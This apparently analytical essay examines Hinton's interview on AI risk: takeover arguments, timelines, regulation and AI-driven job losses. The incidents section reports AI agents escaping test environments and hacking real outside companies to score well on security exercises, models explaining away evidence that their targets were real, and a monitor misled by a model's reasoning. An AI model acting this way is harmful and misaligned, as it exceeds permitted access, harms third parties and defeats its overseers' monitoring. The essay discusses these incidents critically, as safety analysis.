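Huang is right that the number isn't a scientific estimate, and Hinton had already said much the same. There is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate the risk, as there is for bus crashes. But that doesn't make the risk small, and the decision hardly depends on the exact figure, because most people would refuse to board a bus with even a 1% chance of crashing. The bus analogy is a weaker argument for stopping AI altogether, because a passenger can stay at home and lose little, while giving up AI would mean giving up medical advances that Hinton himself expects. Huang is also more cautious than his attack suggests, since he said in the same interview that AI labs that lack control shouldn't ship.

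LeCun argues that the desire to dominate comes from evolution in social animals, not from intelligence, so a clever machine needn't have it. Hinton's point about subgoals answers this, because a machine could seek control as a means to another goal without any inherited desire for it. LeCun also wants to design AI so that it can act only to complete objectives people set, within guardrails built into its architecture. Today's language models instead learn from human writing, including its lying and manipulation, and developers then reward the behaviour they want. Hinton worries that a clever enough model may learn from this how to pass developers' tests. LeCun's design might avoid that problem, but somebody would still have to define harm in terms a machine can apply, and he hasn't shown that the approach works in a system as capable as today's best models.

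Yudkowsky thinks Hinton is too hopeful. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), he and Nate Soares argue that training produces goals nobody chose and that people will get only one attempt with a superintelligence. Hinton accepts much of this, including that "you don't get a second chance" after a takeover. He doesn't accept that extinction is certain, but the only reason he gives is human ingenuity.

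### How soon

In June 2025, Hinton guessed that superintelligence would arrive between 2035 and 2045. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect it much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they say they think AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to Hinton's definition of superintelligence.

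Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. The estimate has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. METR guesses that AI causes some 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at under 4%, so the group is revising a model that has just badly underestimated the speed of progress.

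A larger panel gave much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if they do, a median date of 2050. Together, these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Forecasters with strong track records said 2047. The target was also easier to reach than superintelligence, since it required AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

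The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the acceleration METR describes. One of its shorter-term forecasts already looked slow before the survey closed. The median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but a model reached 3.1 hours in early May. This is a reason to trust the 2050 date less, though it doesn't show that the date is wrong. The ten years Hinton gave as his lower limit in 2025 now looks cautious.

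Some researchers are even more worried. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

### What the 2026 incidents show about wanting

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The agents did this to score higher on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hinton told the *Guardian* that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue agents as science fiction, "and it's all happened".

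Anthropic examined four incidents involving its own models in a September assessment. In each, a Claude model was told during a security exercise that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models then broke into real outside systems. Anthropic found that they tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and were reckless in pursuing the task.

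The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with stronger signs that it wasn't, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped after identifying the systems as real, but continued in most re-runs. A third identified its target as a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise.

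None of this is evidence that the models had a goal of taking over. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. A model with a goal of survival or control could have used many hours of internet access for something other than an exercise. Anthropic was judging its own products, and a model's text doesn't show everything it computes, so METR's independent investigation matters.

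The incidents reveal a gap in premise 3. Hinton says safety depends on AI never wanting to harm people, but these models did harm while trying to do what people had asked. An AI that pursues a task too single-mindedly can be dangerous without any desire for power. That also counts against LeCun's hope that AI will be obedient, unless it follows its guardrails as strictly as it pursues its objectives.

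Premise 4 is stronger as a result. In July Anthropic reported that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that claim as too strong. Its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of its monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. If a company with full access can't establish what a current model believes, nobody is close to proving what a superintelligence would never want. There is some progress. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though Anthropic doubts how far this applies to the real world.

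### From maternal instincts to safety approval

In his Las Vegas talk, two months after the interview, Hinton turned the mother and baby example into a research aim. He proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it cares about people even when it is far more capable than they are, but he didn't know how to do it. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own plan, whose guardrails include empathy and submission to people. The two men disagree more about the size of the danger than about the remedy.

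By October 2026 Hinton had turned to how institutions should regulate AI. In an interview with the podcaster Nayeema Raza, he backed something like the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process for new medicines, according to Huxiu's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), a Chinese report on the conversation. Companies would have to show independent assessors that a model was safe before releasing it. He compared regulation to a steering wheel more than a brake, and thought people might have only a year or two to prepare. He also suggested training models on good behaviour first and showing them bad behaviour later. He opposed letting AIs govern other AIs, though they could help with testing.

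Drug makers can measure side effects in a trial, but nobody has a reliable test for a model's goals. Approval before release may also come too late. Hinton told Raza that a stored model does nothing by itself and that the danger begins when a company runs it, even for testing. To address this earlier stage, the open letter he signed that month calls for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to keep a record of failures. The summer's incidents showed that this would be useful for present models. But if premise 2 is right, containment won't hold a superintelligence that tries to get out, and standards can only give people more time to solve the problem in premise 4.

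Hinton doubts that governments will act without a shock. In early November, TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* reported his warning that regulation may require a serious incident. Later that month he predicted an AI "Chernobyl", according to Kennedy's (2026) *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

### Can anyone slow down?

Hinton told Bartlett, "I don't believe we're going to slow it down." His reason was that companies and countries are competing, and if the United States slowed, China wouldn't. He contrasted AI with the atomic bomb, which was good for only one thing, and argued that AI is useful to too many industries and armies for anyone to give it up.

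Many people in the industry now accept his diagnosis and want to change the conditions behind it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI, but did not agree to slow down themselves. In the letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they acknowledge "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone.

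Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had watched AI advance much faster since about the summer. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably. In a November essay, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists another principle, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Hinton gave Amodei's September plan an A, and an A+ for the courage to publish it.

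Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it, and he doesn't think the industry should police itself. That is a fair objection to voluntary promises, but a weaker one to a law that outsiders enforce and the companies don't write.

Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that both slow down. Only an enforceable rule can make them slow down in that situation. If Altman, Amodei and Musk mean what they say, their problem may be easier, because each would slow down if sure that the others would too. Reliable inspection might then be enough. OpenAI did pause its training after the July break-in, according to Axios, so a company can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. But the AI Futures Project's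 figures from November show progress speeding up, and Amodei's principles are still proposals. Hinton's claim that China would carry on regardless is untested, because the United States hasn't slowed down either.

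## Why Hinton expects job losses and recommends plumbing

AI can put many people out of work without being smarter than they are, if it does routine office work well enough that one person with an AI assistant can replace several without. Hinton thinks this has already begun, and he is much more confident about job losses than about human extinction.

### Muscles, cash machines and clerks

Hinton compares AI to the machines that replaced muscle in the Industrial Revolution. Hardly anyone can earn a living by digging ditches with a spade now, because a machine does it much better. He expects AI to replace "mundane intellectual labour", meaning routine office and clerical work, in the same way, and suggests that one person with an AI assistant might do what ten people did before. When Bartlett repeats the popular reassurance that AI won't take your job but a human using AI will, Hinton agrees,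 and adds that employers will then need far fewer people in many jobs.

Hinton thinks AI will affect jobs differently from the cash machine, the example optimists usually cite. Cash machines didn't put most bank tellers out of work, and Hinton accepts that many tellers moved on to more interesting tasks. The economist James Bessen attributes this to lower costs. A branch with cash machines needed fewer tellers, so it was cheaper to run, and banks opened more branches. (The number of tellers fell later, once customers could bank on their phones.) But a cash machine takes over only one task, which leaves the teller free for others. Hinton argues that if AI can do all routine mental work, it can also do whatever routine job a displaced clerk tries next, so only the "very skilled" would find work it couldn't do.

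Hinton's conclusion depends heavily on that "if". Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* cites the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man could do. Such machines might well have caused mass unemployment, but no one built them. Hinton's premise is far more plausible now than Simon's was then. Still, displaced clerks will be unable to find other work only if AI can do nearly all the jobs open to them more cheaply, and Hinton himself doesn't expect that of physical work for a long time. His comparison with muscle is also inexact, because machines replaced strength much more than dexterity, which is why there are still plumbers.

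### A fifth of the staff, or twice as many

Hinton gives the example of his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. She used to need 25 minutes to read a complaint, think about it and write a reply. Now she scans the letter into a chatbot, checks its draft and occasionally asks for changes, which takes five minutes. She can answer five times as many letters, so if the number of complaints stays the same, the health service needs a fifth of the staff to answer them.

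Hinton doesn't expect doctors to lose their jobs this way. He argues that if AI let each doctor do the work of five, everybody could get far more care without paying extra, and he sees almost no limit to how much care people want. He thinks most jobs are more like his niece's than like a doctor's, but he gives no evidence for this assumption, which his forecast depends on.

One formula covers both cases. Suppose each worker produces k times as much as before and the price falls in proportion, to 1/k of what it was. Demand elasticity, written ε, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If ε stays constant, customers buy k^ε times as much. Since each worker also produces k times as much, employment changes by a factor of

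k^ε / k = k^(ε−1)

For k = 5, as with the niece's letters, this gives:

| Demand elasticity ε | Quantity bought | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 0.45 times |
| 1 | 5 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 2.2 times |

Complaints are close to the first row, because complaining is already free and few people will complain more often because replies have become cheaper to write. Hinton's remark about doctors implies an elasticity of exactly 1. Patients spend the same money, get five times as much care and need the same number of doctors. For the number of doctors to double, patients would have to use about ten times as much care, which is hard to imagine, if only because appointments take up their time. His niece also works in health care, so the elasticity has to describe a particular service rather than a whole industry.

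The formula assumes that competition passes the whole saving on to customers, that wages are the only cost and that the AI is free. If wages are only half the cost, a fivefold gain in productivity lowers the price to 60% of what it was, not 20%. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 2.15 times as much and employment falls to 43% of its old level, whereas under the formula it would more than double.

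It also assumes that k applies to the whole job. If letters take up 60% of the niece's week and AI doesn't help with the rest, her work still takes 52% of the time it used to, and the health service needs about half the staff.

Even when AI does save time, output may not rise much. Suppose AI lets programmers write code three times as fast, but the people who review and test it can't keep up, so the company releases only 25% more software. If demand is fixed, the company would still need 80% of its programmers, rather than the third you would calculate from coding speed alone.

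### The radiologists

Hinton made a similar forecast at a Toronto conference in 2016, when he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, and Chicago Booth Review reports backlogs of more than a month at some hospitals and imaging centres. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, including tools that spot possible tumours and help draft reports. But radiologists also check a scan against the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is, tell other people what they found and sign the report.

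In May 2025, a month before the interview, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly about radiology. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His defense is partly fair, since software has become useful for reading scans. But he had given people career advice, and anyone who followed it missed a decade of strong demand for radiologists. His defense also makes the forecast impossible to refute, because any failure can be attributed to timing.

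His own point about health care is a better explanation. When scans get easier to read, doctors can order more of them, though an ageing population has also raised demand. In 2025 he at least asks whether demand will grow, which he didn't do in 2016. He still moves quickly from AI doing tasks to AI replacing jobs when he says that paralegals are "not going to be needed for very long".

### Call centres, paralegals and new graduates

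"If I worked in a call centre, I'd be terrified," Hinton tells Bartlett. Bartlett then says the head of a major company told him in private messages that it had gone from just over 7,000 employees to 3,600 and would be down to 3,000 by the end of the summer, because AI agents could handle 80% of customer-service enquiries. Bartlett names neither the person nor the company, so nobody can verify this. He also doesn't say how many of the lost jobs were in customer service or whether the company had other reasons to shrink.

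The industry as a whole has shrunk much less. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show a fall from a year earlier, and the most recent fall is the steepest. Other office work kept growing in middle-income countries, so a general slump is an unlikely cause there. Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, reports a Gartner survey of 275 customer-service leaders, of whom 21% said their organisations had cut human agents because of AI, by 16.7% on average. If those organisations were of typical size and the others cut nobody, the cuts amount to about 3.5% of all agents.

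The Philippine outsourcing industry was still growing in August, according to Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026). Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who thinks AI is fuelling the industry's growth. Companies may be moving calls to cheaper countries while the total shrinks, which would fit Revelio Labs' finding that the decline began in rich countries.

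The numbers may be modest partly because early AI tools didn't save call centres much time. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, describes a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 15%. Novices and less-skilled workers gained 30%, while the best agents gained nothing. If the number of calls stays fixed, a 15% gain reduces the staff needed by 13%. AI systems that handle calls on their own could reduce it much further.

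There is less evidence about paralegals. SIEPR cites research in which an AI tool sped up young lawyers' work, such as drafting contracts, but the research measured how fast they did tasks, not whether jobs were lost. In projections published in 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expected the number of paralegals to stay roughly flat until 2034.

The strongest evidence for Hinton's prediction of job losses concerns people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the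 rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the falls are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them.

The same study found no economy-wide job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Fortune (2026) reports that critics have blamed rising interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and remote work. "Whatever it is," Brynjolfsson replied, "it's not going away." He has a good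 case that the gap is persisting, because it widened from 15% to 19% in about a year, long after interest rates had peaked.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It uses a US government household survey to examine unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Their unemployment rate didn't spike compared with the previous four summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

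Both findings can be true. Office hiring can weaken without unemployment rising, because a graduate who wanted an office job but took one in a shop counts as employed. The household survey is also less precise for small groups than payroll records, so it could miss a modest effect.

For the workforce as a whole, SIEPR finds that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 in the least exposed fifth. A large Danish study found that AI had changed what workers do but not their employment, hours or earnings. Brookings, in a review, considers it premature to claim that AI has harmed particular groups of workers. Hinton's forecast has no deadline, so none of this refutes it. But a weaker job market for beginners and a 5% fall in call-centre jobs are much smaller effects than the one he predicts, which is that AI is "going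 to replace everybody" in routine office work.

### "Train to be a plumber"

Hinton recommends plumbing twice in the interview. About halfway through, Bartlett asks what career advice he would give people in a world of superintelligence. Hinton answers that for the meantime "a good bet would be to be a plumber", because AI will take a long time to match people at physical manipulation. Near the end, Bartlett asks what he would tell his own children. Hinton says they have enough money because he worked at Google for ten years, but if they didn't, he would tell them to train as plumbers.

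The opening trailer places Hinton's line "Train to be a plumber", from the end of the interview, between Bartlett's question about superintelligence and Bartlett's reply, "I'm going to become a plumber", both from the middle. This makes plumbing sound like Hinton's answer to superintelligence. In the full conversation, he recommends it for the years before superintelligence arrives, and says that after that "nothing remains" that people do better.

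When Hinton first mentioned plumbing, Bartlett objected that it would last only "until the humanoid robots show up". Carmakers are already testing humanoid robots in their factories, but a production line is much easier for a robot than the space under a sink, because the same parts keep arriving in an orderly place. Errors also compound, so a robot that got each step right 95% of the time and couldn't correct its mistakes would complete only 36% of repairs that took 20 steps.

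Engineers now use language models to control robots, so the progress that threatens office work may also help robots do manual work. Plumbing looks safe for several years, but it is much less clear that it will stay safe for a whole career. An apprenticeship takes four or five years, so someone who started one after watching the interview will qualify around 2030 and would want the trade to last into the 2060s.

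Plumbing also takes mental work. Wagedex's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, a page built on government data, includes planning pipe layouts and reading blueprints among the tasks and puts critical thinking first among the skills. AI could make that knowledge cheaper before robots can do the physical work.

Hinton tells Bartlett that plumbers are "pretty well paid", which is roughly right for the United States. Their median pay was $62,970 in 2024, according to BLS's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, compared with about $49,500 for all workers. But Wagedex calculates from government figures that plumbers' median pay rose by 15.7% between 2019 and 2025, while pay in the median occupation rose by 24.5%. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same years, so a typical plumber's pay buys less than it did in 2019.

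Plumbing also doesn't have room for many newcomers, so Hinton's advice can work for one person but not for a whole class of displaced clerks. BLS counted 504,500 plumbing jobs in 2024 and expected 22,700 more by 2034. There are about 44,000 openings a year, but most of them replace people who leave. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts a loss of 752,100 office and administrative support jobs between 2025 and 2035. If one in ten of those workers became a plumber, there would be about three of them for each new plumbing job.

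By contrast, BLS expects private health care and social assistance to add over 2.2 million jobs in the same decade. These projections fit Hinton's contrast between clerks and doctors, but they can't test his fear of mass joblessness, because they assume full employment and technological progress at its historical pace. Some health jobs are also as hands-on as plumbing. Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is short about 600 radiologic technologists, who carry out X-rays and scans. They earn a median of about $142,000 there and don't need a bachelor's degree. Jones has an interest in recruiting them, because he helps run workforce training at a hospital system that needs them, but the pay is attractive.

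Some young people are already acting on this kind of reasoning. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes Keon Davis, a marketing student who became a primary-school teacher after seeing ChatGPT do the tasks he had been given as an intern. The number of people aged 24 and under in registered US apprenticeships rose by 20% between 2022 and 2024, but that figure covers every trade and predates Hinton's interview. Yoder found little research on how many people are retraining because of AI.

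### Money without work

The formula for employment applies when customers get the whole benefit of higher productivity through lower prices. If a company keeps its prices the same, customers buy no more than before, employment falls to 1/k of its earlier level, and the saved wages become profit. Hinton worries about this outcome. He says a big rise in productivity would make everybody better off in a society that shared things fairly, but he expects the people AI replaces to lose, while the companies that supply it and those that use it gain. He thinks the gap between rich and poor shows how nice a society is, and that a wide gap leads rich people to shut themselves away and put others in "mass jails".

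When Bartlett suggests a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, Hinton calls it "a good start" because it stops people starving. He doesn't think it is enough, because many people's identity depends on their job and paying them the same money "just to sit around" would hurt their dignity. Near the end, he adds that people need to feel useful and that large numbers of unemployed people won't be happy even with a basic income.

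The best-known test of a basic income supports only the first half of his view. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month with no conditions, and they reported being more satisfied with their lives than other unemployed people did. Because everyone in the comparison was out of work, the trial can't show whether a payment makes up for losing a job. Hinton's retirement suggests that purpose doesn't have to come from an employer. He jokes that he is "unemployed" and so can say what he likes, and he has made warning people about AI his main mission. But he also has savings, a Nobel Prize and an audience of millions, which a laid-off call-centre worker would not have.
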